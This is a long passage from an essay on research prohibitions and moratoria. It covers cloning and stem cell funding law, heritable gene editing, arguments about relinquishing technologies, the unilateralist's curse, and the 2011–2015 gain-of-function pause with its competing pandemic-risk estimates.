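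Almost everyone accepted the safety argument. Cloning had produced one lamb from 277 eggs, and miscarriages and abnormal newborns were common in cloned animals, so a human attempt would have been reckless. But this argument supports only a moratorium, since animal experiments might one day make cloning safer. The legal texts of 1998 and 2005 invoke human dignity and set no date or condition for ending the ban. In 2002 Kass's council voted ten to seven to recommend a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a four-year moratorium on research cloning, the harder question, but Congress did not act on the recommendation.

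### Dickey-Wicker and the meaning of "research"

Because Congress could not agree on criminal laws, the United States regulated embryo research mainly by refusing to fund it. Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the annual law that funds the NIH. The amendment forbids the agency to fund the creation of human embryos for research, or "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed".

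Congress wrote the Dickey-Wicker Amendment chiefly to stop President Clinton from funding work on embryos left over from IVF, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011). In 1998, James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin, using money from the company Geron, grew the first lasting lines of human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into nearly any of the body's 200 or so cell types. Obtaining them destroys an embryo, but the cells then multiply for years, and other laboratories can use them without destroying another. The drafters had not had to consider whether research on such cells counts as research in which embryos "are destroyed".

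In 1999 the health department's lawyer decided that the amendment did not apply to stem cells because they are not embryos. President Bush found this too permissive, and in August 2001 he limited federal money to the roughly 60 cell lines that already existed, so that it would not reward the destruction of more embryos. President Obama removed the cutoff date in 2009, and the NIH began to support work on newer lines from donated IVF embryos.

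Two scientists who worked only with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, then sued, which they could do because they competed with embryonic stem cell researchers for NIH grants. They argued that "research" means the whole process, starting when somebody takes the embryo apart. A district judge agreed in 2010 and ordered the NIH to stop funding the field. In *Sherley v. Sebelius*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order. It noted that the amendment uses the present tense ("are destroyed") and held that "research" could mean either a single project or an extended process. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so the NIH could choose the narrower meaning. Judge Henderson dissented and accused her colleagues of "linguistic jujitsu".

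The scientists tried once more with a better argument, that funding stem cell projects increases demand for new lines and so puts more embryos at risk. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012) because Congress had not banned funding for research that only gives others an incentive to destroy embryos. In practice, private or state money paid for deriving the cells, and federal money could pay for all later work. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies on such questions, so a court interpreting a similar phrase now would have to decide for itself which reading was best.

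### What the 2001 limit did to American research

Bush's limit on cell lines gave economists an unusual chance to measure the effect of a funding ban. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells that the NIH had listed just before the decision. They counted how often later papers cited these 16 and recorded whether each citing paper's lead contact was in the United States.

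A fall in the American share would be weak evidence, on its own, that the funding rule had an effect, since other countries were catching up in many sciences. The study therefore compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, which shared this trend but was not subject to the rule. It used 51 founding papers on RNA interference. Both fields had taken off in 1998 with American breakthroughs, and few laboratories could switch from one to the other. The statistical model also adjusted for each founding paper's popularity, its age and the calendar year. If American scientists kept pace with foreigners in citing the RNA papers, but produced only 59 stem cell citations where that pattern predicted 100, the estimated loss would be 41%.

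That is in fact the average that the model gives for 2002 to 2007, though the paper's abstract puts the shortfall at 35 to 40%. The loss was far from constant:

| Period | American follow-on work, relative to the rest of the world and to the RNA comparison |
|---|---|
| 2001 | About 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | About 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | About 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

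Research at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while research elsewhere recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and kept its work physically separate from federally funded laboratories, as the rules required. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners dropped in 2001 but not afterward. The first state grants for research projects came in December 2005, too late to have started the recovery.

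Bush's limit cannot have caused most of the decline in 2001, because he announced it in August and research usually takes six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze pending grants, had already discouraged researchers. They also tried other stem cell research as the comparison instead of RNA interference, and a clear American loss then appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They considered this a poor comparison because scientists shut out of one kind of stem cell work could move to the other.

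Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and found that 34% had at least one American author, the same share as for RNA interference. They concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect. But only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years, so a sharp drop at the beginning hardly shows in the total. The two studies are compatible if the limit weakened American science's position in a young field for a few years and had little effect after that.

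The second study also covers countries with stricter policies, such as Germany and Italy. Ten such countries produced only 11% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 28% of other stem cell papers. This suggests that legal prohibitions suppress research more than refusing to fund it does, although the classification of countries is rough. For instance, Vakili and colleagues classed Japan as constrained, whereas Furman and colleagues classed it as permissive. Some of the missing work moved abroad, a general problem discussed in the next section.

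### Heritable gene editing

Gene editing has cured or helped patients by changing cells in their own bodies, but a person who develops from an edited embryo can pass the change on to descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The edit altered a gene and was meant to make the girls resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child, so the edit exposed the girls to the risk of unintended mutations for very little benefit.

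China's guidelines had forbidden pregnancies with gene-edited embryos since 2003, but violating them carried no serious penalty. A court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years for practicing medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on making genetically edited children. The group included two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and also Paul Berg, 45 years after his letter on recombinant DNA. They proposed that governments promise to allow no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, examined the science and ethics, and found broad agreement among its own citizens. Laboratory research, including the experiments needed to assess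 safety, could continue as long as nobody placed an edited embryo in a womb.

Governments did not adopt the plan. In 2020 an international commission of scientific academies instead described the conditions for a cautious first use, which would be limited to serious single-gene diseases and to couples who otherwise had little or no chance of having an unaffected child. In May 2025 three organizations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members treat existing patients and have an obvious interest in keeping that work separate from the creation of edited babies, though their safety concerns could still be valid.

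Seventy countries have laws against editing embryos for reproduction, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). The United States bans the practice indirectly. A clinic needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration to try such a treatment, and since late 2015 Congress has used the agency's yearly funding law to forbid it from considering any application for one. Privately funded research on edited embryos remains legal.

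The technology has meanwhile improved. The original CRISPR tool breaks both strands of DNA, and in embryos this has sometimes caused large unintended changes or even the loss of a chromosome. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA, and two new studies have used it in early human embryos with much greater precision. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at UCLA who was not involved in the studies, told Hunt that she had considered embryo editing "a non-starter" six years ago but that it now seemed possible for treating disease. Scientists still see large obstacles to safely editing an embryo meant for pregnancy.

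Several start-ups are pursuing heritable gene editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, the last of which closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, now runs Origin Genomics in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that the company extracts stem cells from donated embryos with disease mutations and tests its editing tools on those cells. Tie hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to let the FDA consider human trials.

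Nicole and Asaf Ezra are among the donors and have also invested in the company. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes growths in the digestive system, which can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. Doctors can already test IVF embryos and transfer only those without the mutation, which weakens the case for editing. But after several rounds of IVF, the couple had obtained only one healthy embryo, and the resulting pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

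Good safety data would satisfy only some of the critics. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR he fears that a rushed mistake would set back a technique that might eventually help such families. Katie Hasson, who runs the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group, objects to where the technique could lead and points to investors who talk openly about engineering better humans. Tie says she wants only to prevent disease. The law professor R. Alta Charo worries that clinics will open in countries with looser rules and that patients will travel to them. A limit on what the FDA may review can do little to prevent this.

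## General arguments for and against giving up a line of research

In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" for giving up whole fields of research in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. He feared that all three might produce things that copy themselves, so the effects of a single accident or attack could keep spreading. He also feared that knowledge alone, without rare materials or a government laboratory, might one day be enough to cause mass destruction. He considered defenses but rejected them because protective nanomachines, for example, might attack the living things around them. The only realistic choice he saw was relinquishment, "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". His models were the treaties on biological and chemical weapons and the US decision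 to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had helped to alarm Joy, wrote the best-known reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but thought Joy wanted to ban far too much. He argued that nanotechnology results from miniaturization across many industries, so there is no single project to stop. In his view, abandoning broad fields would deny treatments to people with cancer and push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves. Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists never build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which self-copying machines have to get their copying instructions from a secure central server, which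 could withhold them.

Kurzweil's version still bans a whole class of research, so the two men disagreed mainly about how broad the class should be. A narrow ban lets researchers legally pursue most of the benefits, which gives them less reason to work in secret. But a narrow ban depends on someone finding a safer way to do the same job, and Kurzweil admitted that the central-server design is impossible for ordinary living organisms.

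### Small risks add up

Suppose a committee approves 200 projects, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. Every one of them looks safe. The chance that all 200 end without a disaster is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.82, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

A committee that reviews one project at a time may never see that figure, which is a reason to make some decisions about the whole class of research.

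The result depends heavily on the 0.1% risk per project, which is invented. A risk of 0.01% gives a total of 2%, and a risk of 1% gives 87%. The next section discusses attempts to estimate the real figure for pandemics. The calculation also assumes that the projects fail independently and all carry the same risk. If two of the 200 carried a 10% risk each and the others carried none, the average would still be 0.1% and the total would be 19%, but a committee that recognized those two could refuse them and let the other 198 go ahead. The case for a ban is therefore strongest when reviewers cannot tell which projects are dangerous.

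A field may also be slow to learn from experience how dangerous its research is. If each project carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, there is an 82% chance that 200 projects will all go well, so 200 successes are weak evidence of whether the risk is 0.1% or zero. It would take about 3,000 successes before the absence of a disaster became surprising. Recombinant DNA researchers had produced millions of clones by 1983, but a field with a few dozen experiments a year would need generations to reach 3,000.

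The calculation also omits the benefits. If each project is worth a 0.1% risk, 200 of them are together worth an 18% risk, provided that the benefits add up as the risks do. They may not, because researchers probably learn less from the two-hundredth experiment on a virus than from the first, and it can be just as dangerous. Some disasters would be so bad that no realistic benefit could make up for them. In milder cases, a limit on the total risk that a committee may approve would solve the problem without a ban.

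### The unilateralist's curse

When several laboratories can each decide whether to pursue a line of research, instead of one committee deciding for all of them, the research goes ahead if the most optimistic laboratory chooses to do it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that research then goes ahead more often than it should, even if every laboratory wants only the common good.

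Imagine that ten laboratories have each worked out how to make a virus more dangerous, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory considers the question honestly and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the prize the most. In their model, each actor's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor mistakenly judges the action worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many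 other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

An actor who knows about the curse should require more than a slightly favorable estimate before going ahead. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, the best rule for two actors is to go ahead only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54. For four actors, the threshold is 1.

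The 40% figure assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. But they read the same papers and talk to each other, and if they all made the same mistakes, the chance would fall to 5%. The figure also assumes that one laboratory can cause the entire harm, which is reasonable for publishing a dangerous method but less so for accidents, whose number grows with the number of laboratories. On the other hand, the model leaves out ambition and profit, which would make somebody more likely to go ahead.

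Any method of deciding together removes most of the curse, so a ban isn't required. If the ten laboratories voted and followed the majority, at least six would have to be wrong for the group to make the wrong decision, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million if their errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium as a case in which scientists waited for a joint decision. A national law, however, may only shift the problem from laboratories to countries, because the country with the most favorable view of the research is the most likely to allow it.

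The same mathematics is also an argument against caution. If a valuable project needs approval from ten bodies, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will block it. A ban that can be lifted only by unanimous agreement has the same problem.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own advice. Many advances came from people who ignored their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. They answer that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were often so deferential that some rashness helped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. The objection is also weaker for irreversible harm, such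 as the spread of rabbits in Australia, than for a wrong theory that scientists can later discard.

### Who reviews, and what inspectors can see

Another argument for bans is that they give reviewers, who may share the applicants' interests, less room to be lenient. Scientists usually review others in their own field, and all of them benefit when the field succeeds. NIH wrote the safety rules for the recombinant DNA research it funded.

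Officials can have the opposite bias. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI, points out that regulators are blamed when something they approve goes badly. They get little credit for a good approval and are rarely held responsible for a wrong refusal. So whether review is too lenient or too strict depends a good deal on who does it.

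A clear prohibition is also easier to check, because an inspector only has to find out whether the work took place, not whether somebody's risk assessment was sound. This advantage disappears if forbidden and permitted work look alike, as Joy recognized when he wrote about verification. AI Impacts contrasts nuclear power plants, whose construction anyone can see fairly early, with data centers, where training an AI model may look much like updating a search engine.

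### What a ban can cost

Caution about research can do serious harm. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but ethical objections delayed the first one for covid until after several vaccines had won approval. Grace (2022) notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of these deaths a vaccine would have prevented, since the trials might have failed.

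Challenge trials also illustrate an objection that the American law professor Cass Sunstein made to the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until somebody has proved it safe. It therefore forbids the trial, because infecting a volunteer might kill him, but it also forbids delaying the vaccine, because the delay might kill many more people. Sunstein concluded that the principle rules out every option, including the precaution, and that it seems to give guidance only because people focus on one of the risks. His objection defeats the strong principle as a general rule, but not a ban whose supporters have compared the risks on both sides. Sunstein himself accepted special precautions against catastrophes.

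Some critics doubt that anyone can make this comparison. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who asked whether cars had, on balance, been good or bad for society. He argued that if people cannot answer that in hindsight, they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to give up. This is a good argument against vaguely justified bans, but a person can be unsure about cars and still be confident that an engineered plague would be bad. A committee that approves a project also has to forecast its effects, just as one that bans it does.

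A ban can also stop people from learning how to make the work safe. Activists have opposed even small experiments in climate engineering, partly because nobody has shown it to be safe, and AI Impacts replies that this opposition is why the evidence is missing. In nuclear power, construction costs at first fell by a steady fraction with each doubling of capacity. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely. A moratorium based on risk should therefore exempt safety research. The scientists who proposed a moratorium on heritable gene editing in 2019 intended such an exemption.

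Bans can remain after the reasons for them are gone, because an official who lifts one takes the blame for whatever follows. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, recounts that even an imaginary ban lasted for centuries in England, where people did not pursue mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The recombinant DNA rules are an encouraging exception, since NIH had a procedure for revising them and relaxed them within a few years. A badly drafted definition is harder to fix when it is in a statute, as with the German law that probably criminalized a treatment for mitochondrial disease that its drafters had never imagined.

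### Does the work simply move elsewhere?

A ban could make the world more dangerous if the forbidden research continues where people are less careful. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, questions how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on these technologies, and calls coercive enforcement a "frightening dystopia".

Research does not move easily from one country to another. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need skilled people, money and the rule of law, and that if regulation crushes such a center, it usually does not reappear in another country. Russia and China approved covid vaccines under looser rules before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. This comparison is only suggestive, since the vaccines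 also used different methods. The essay's distinction between inventing and copying is more important. Once a technology exists, other countries can copy designs they know will work, so a ban has a better chance before anyone has succeeded.

The stem cell studies support both sides to some extent. Strict national laws seem to have reduced embryonic stem cell research in the countries that passed them. But the figures for Bush's funding limit compare American scientists with foreign ones, so a fall in the American share could mean that Americans did less or that foreigners did more. An increase abroad would be displacement only if the American policy caused it. Even then, the danger would grow only if the foreign laboratories were less safe, and some countries that allowed embryo research, such as Britain, regulated it closely.

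Secret work is more worrying. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after joining the 1972 convention against them, one of the treaties that Joy cited as a model.

### Delay and differential development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological work nearly stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, a ban on one line of research cannot succeed forever while the rest of science continues.

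Historical examples can hardly refute the conjecture, because it gives no dates and any missing technology may still arrive later. The lack of dates also makes the conjecture a weak objection to a moratorium, since a ban that delays a dangerous capability by 40 years may be well worth having if people use the time to prepare.

Verfassungsblog describes differential technological development as speeding up defensive and safeguarding technologies while slowing down hazardous ones. It is a middle position between Joy and his critics because it focuses on the order in which technologies arrive. Asilomar is an early example, since researchers had to wait for weakened bacteria before resuming some of the riskier experiments. For AI, Grace suggests shifting money and people from building large, poorly understood systems to understanding them.

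Favoring defensive research works only if a defense is possible and somebody can tell which research is defensive. Joy doubted that a defense was possible. Kurzweil was more hopeful and pointed to antivirus software, estimating that the harm from computer viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. He expected people to respond much more forcefully to a threat that could kill them. They may, but a fast-spreading organism might not leave them time. Defensive research is also hard to identify, since a study of how a virus escapes a vaccine could help someone improve the vaccine or defeat it.

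### Has restraint ever worked?

Katja Grace disputes the claim, often made by people who consider a ban hopeless, that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology. She lists ten kinds of counterexample, including human cloning, nuclear energy and recreational drug development, where she guesses that concern about safety or ethics has drastically slowed research or use. Grace also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose, even when nobody is resisting a technology. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that mold affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn this into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

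AI Impacts has examined a few cases more closely. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates of what people gave up:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Climate engineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents |
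| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during covid | Ethics boards with more reason to fear approving than refusing |

These figures are very rough. For nuclear power, the group's own summary of the cases puts the cost as high as tens of billions of dollars a year. It is also unclear who was tempted. For example, a faster vaccine would have saved many lives but might not have earned its maker much more. According to the summary, this is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

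Maas has collected far more examples, though he has studied most of them less thoroughly. His preliminary list has about 160 candidates, many of which he said still needed much more analysis. The list includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states considered or began, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. But some of his examples of delay have little to do with restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a taste for touring and to the idea that gasoline cars were more masculine, but poor batteries must have mattered as well.

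The way these researchers chose their cases limits what anyone can conclude from them. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looked for possible examples by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, and then picked a promising one to study. Nobody drew a sample of all tempting technologies and counted how many were given up. Maas raises the opposite problem, that unbuilt technologies tend to end up as obscure footnotes, so any list probably misses many. The collections are good evidence against the claim that restraint never works, since a few solid cases would refute it, but they cannot show how often it works.

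Past cases give some idea of how long restraint lasts and when it is easier. Most of the evidence AI Impacts has found is for global pauses of about 50 years. Maas thinks states and companies have found it easier to hold back when a technology took long and uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions weak or absent for AI.

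A ban on AI may also need to be more effective than the restrictions on nuclear power. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will probably think two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so preventing most of the plants would address most of their concern. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case preventing most such systems would not be enough.

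## Gain-of-function research: from voluntary pause to case review, 2011 to 2023

In 2011 the question of whether to ban a class of research or judge each project separately came up again, this time over gain-of-function research on viruses. The term covers any work that gives an organism new or stronger properties, and most of that work is harmless. The dispute is over the small part that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

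### The ferret experiments

By 2011, H5N1 bird influenza had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it from birds, because the virus did not spread from person to person, but health officials feared that it might evolve to do so. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether that was possible. Both produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for humans in influenza studies.

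The results were a warning that nature might do the same. But two laboratories now also held viruses that might start a pandemic if they escaped, and the teams' papers could help others make them. US officials sent the drafts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on legitimate research that others could misuse. The board, which had no power to block publication, first advised the journals to leave out certain details (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In March 2012 it reversed itself and supported full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The government had no general policy on whether anyone should do such experiments, so the board was reviewing work that was already finished.

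### Sixty days that became a year

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on research leading to H5N1 viruses that were more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. As with the recombinant DNA letter of 1974, the signers included those with the most to lose. But Berg's committee had stopped because it was unsure the work was safe, whereas the influenza researchers said their work was safe and important and that they were stopping to give others time to debate it.

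The researchers extended the pause because 60 days was not enough. Almost eight months later, three leading influenza researchers called for the work to resume, arguing that the conditions for resuming it "have been met in some countries" and nearly met in others. At an international workshop in December 2012, NIH presented a draft policy for funding such work. The original signatories and one more scientist declared the moratorium over in January 2013, and NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), published the final policy in February. The pause therefore lasted about as long as the US government took to write its first rules, although the researchers themselves decided when to end it.

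The 2013 rules introduced review of individual experiments expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and HHS soon added H7N9, another bird influenza. Each project had to meet seven criteria and get approval from officials above the funding agency. The most important criterion, in Epstein's view, was that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. Otherwise, the research would protect people against a disease that only the research was likely to cause.

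### The funding pause of October 2014

A series of accidents in 2014 made this review look insufficient. In June, an error at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed as many as 75 of its scientists to anthrax, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. A few weeks later, government employees found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. CDC also discovered H5N1 contamination in samples of a mild bird influenza. The accidents showed that even leading government laboratories could lose track of what they were handling, though none involved gain-of-function research.

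Scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group urged a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had quantified the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do the work safely and that nobody could calculate its benefits accurately, because the results are often unexpected.

On October 17, 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated to confer attributes to influenza, MERS, or SARS viruses" that would make them more pathogenic or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Whether the restriction covered a project therefore depended on both the virus involved and a prediction that the work would make it more dangerous.

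The pause combined a funding ban with a request to stop voluntarily. It stopped work the government had commissioned under contract, but only asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which it hoped to do in less than a year. HHS, which funded most of the affected work, took more than three years to adopt one.

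### What the definition caught

The definition covered much more than the ferret experiments because "influenza" meant any influenza virus, including seasonal ones, and "mammals" included mice. Days after the announcement, researchers told the NSABB how this would affect their work. KCUR (2014) reported that one of them, Subbarao, warned that the pause would stop efforts to develop a small animal model for MERS, an animal in which researchers could study the disease and test treatments, during an outbreak. Adapting a human virus so that it makes a mouse ill increases its pathogenicity in a mammal, even if it makes the virus no more dangerous to people.

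Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital said her order to stop work covered surveillance of circulating influenza viruses. The official announcement had exempted the testing of natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. In answers published in November, the U.S. Government (2014) confirmed that surveillance should continue as long as researchers did not enhance the samples. Vaccine development had no such exemption, so work to produce the fast-growing virus strains that manufacturers need could fall under the pause if a strain was expected to cause worse disease in mammals.

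The moratorium covered projects based on their expected results, regardless of their purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* incorrectly describes it as applying to projects whose "intent" is to enhance a virus. A scientist who adapted a virus to mice to test a drug had no such intent, but her project still met the definition.

Because the ban defined the class by the outcome of the research, NIH had to review the 18 projects it had first identified as possibly affected one at a time to decide which ones the ban covered. According to the minutes of the NSABB (2014) meeting that November, a project's program officer reviewed it first, then an internal committee, then the institute's leadership, and finally the director of NIH.

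The pause had affected 21 projects by the time it ended, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Root (2014) reported in *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* that NIH began to release some of the MERS and influenza studies within about two months. Francis Collins, the agency's director, said in 2017 that it had made exceptions for ten of the 21, five on influenza and five on MERS. Exceptions for nearly half the projects suggest that the definition was too broad, but they also show that the government could correct it quickly without rewriting the policy.

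### Two estimates of the risk

The argument for the pause depended on how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) tried to estimate this probability for influenza. They supported the pause and offered their calculation as an example for others to improve.

They started with infections among laboratory workers. Over seven years, US laboratories that handled the most closely regulated pathogens and toxins reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. These laboratories had operated for a combined 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of influenza outbreaks suggested a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a worldwide epidemic. Hence:

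0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year

Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about 7 billion in 2014. A new strain might kill 1% to 60% of the people it infected. Multiplying these figures gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower number seems to be a typo for about 20 million, the figure on which the paper's final result is based. That result, an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, is an average. In nearly every year nobody would die, and very rarely many millions would.

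Lipsitch and Inglesby say the estimate could be too high because, for example, laboratories doing this research often have extra safeguards, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The estimate could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, while the four infections all come from level 3.

In January 2015, Fouchier used the same accident data in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* to reach a very different estimate for his own laboratory, to which ten people had access. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he began with a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He then divided it by 10 to account for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, protective equipment and trained staff. He reduced the rate further for vaccination, which he assumed was 65% effective,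 and for antiviral drugs, which he assumed were 80% effective.

He also divided the chance that an infected worker would start an epidemic by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the worker would be in quarantine, and by 2 because the ferret virus would probably spread less well in people.

| Estimate for one laboratory in one year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
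|---|---|---|
| A worker is infected | 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in 1 million |
| That infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | Less than 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Both happen | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier called the risk negligible and pointed out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. His estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, because he put the chance of infection 2,000 times lower and the chance that it spreads 20,000 times lower.

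### The assumption that separates them

Fouchier multiplied many reductions together, which assumes that each safeguard works even when the others have failed. But some failures defeat several safeguards at once. A worker who does not notice an exposure will not receive antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. If someone mistakenly sends live virus to another laboratory, the people there may not be vaccinated.

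In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) noted that in all three recent CDC incidents, staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless. If only one infection in 100 happens this way, to an unvaccinated person and without anyone noticing, the overall chance that an infection spreads cannot fall below 1% of its original value. If Fouchier is right that the virus is half as transmissible, that minimum is 0.025% to 0.3%, which is already a hundred times his figure.

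His other reductions are also doubtful. He acknowledged that he had no data for the tenfold improvement he attributed to better equipment and training, although he considered the figure conservative. Many workers in the original accident data already had vaccines and drugs, so subtracting these benefits counts them twice. The absence of viral infections is also weaker evidence than it seems, because by a standard statistical rule, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Laboratories in several other countries had reported viral infections.

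Fouchier was right that a specially built laboratory should be safer than the average one. But even if it were 100 times safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the expected toll would still be 20 to 14,000 deaths a year. One in 33 billion is not credible as the total risk, because the chance that one of the assumptions behind it is wrong is far greater.

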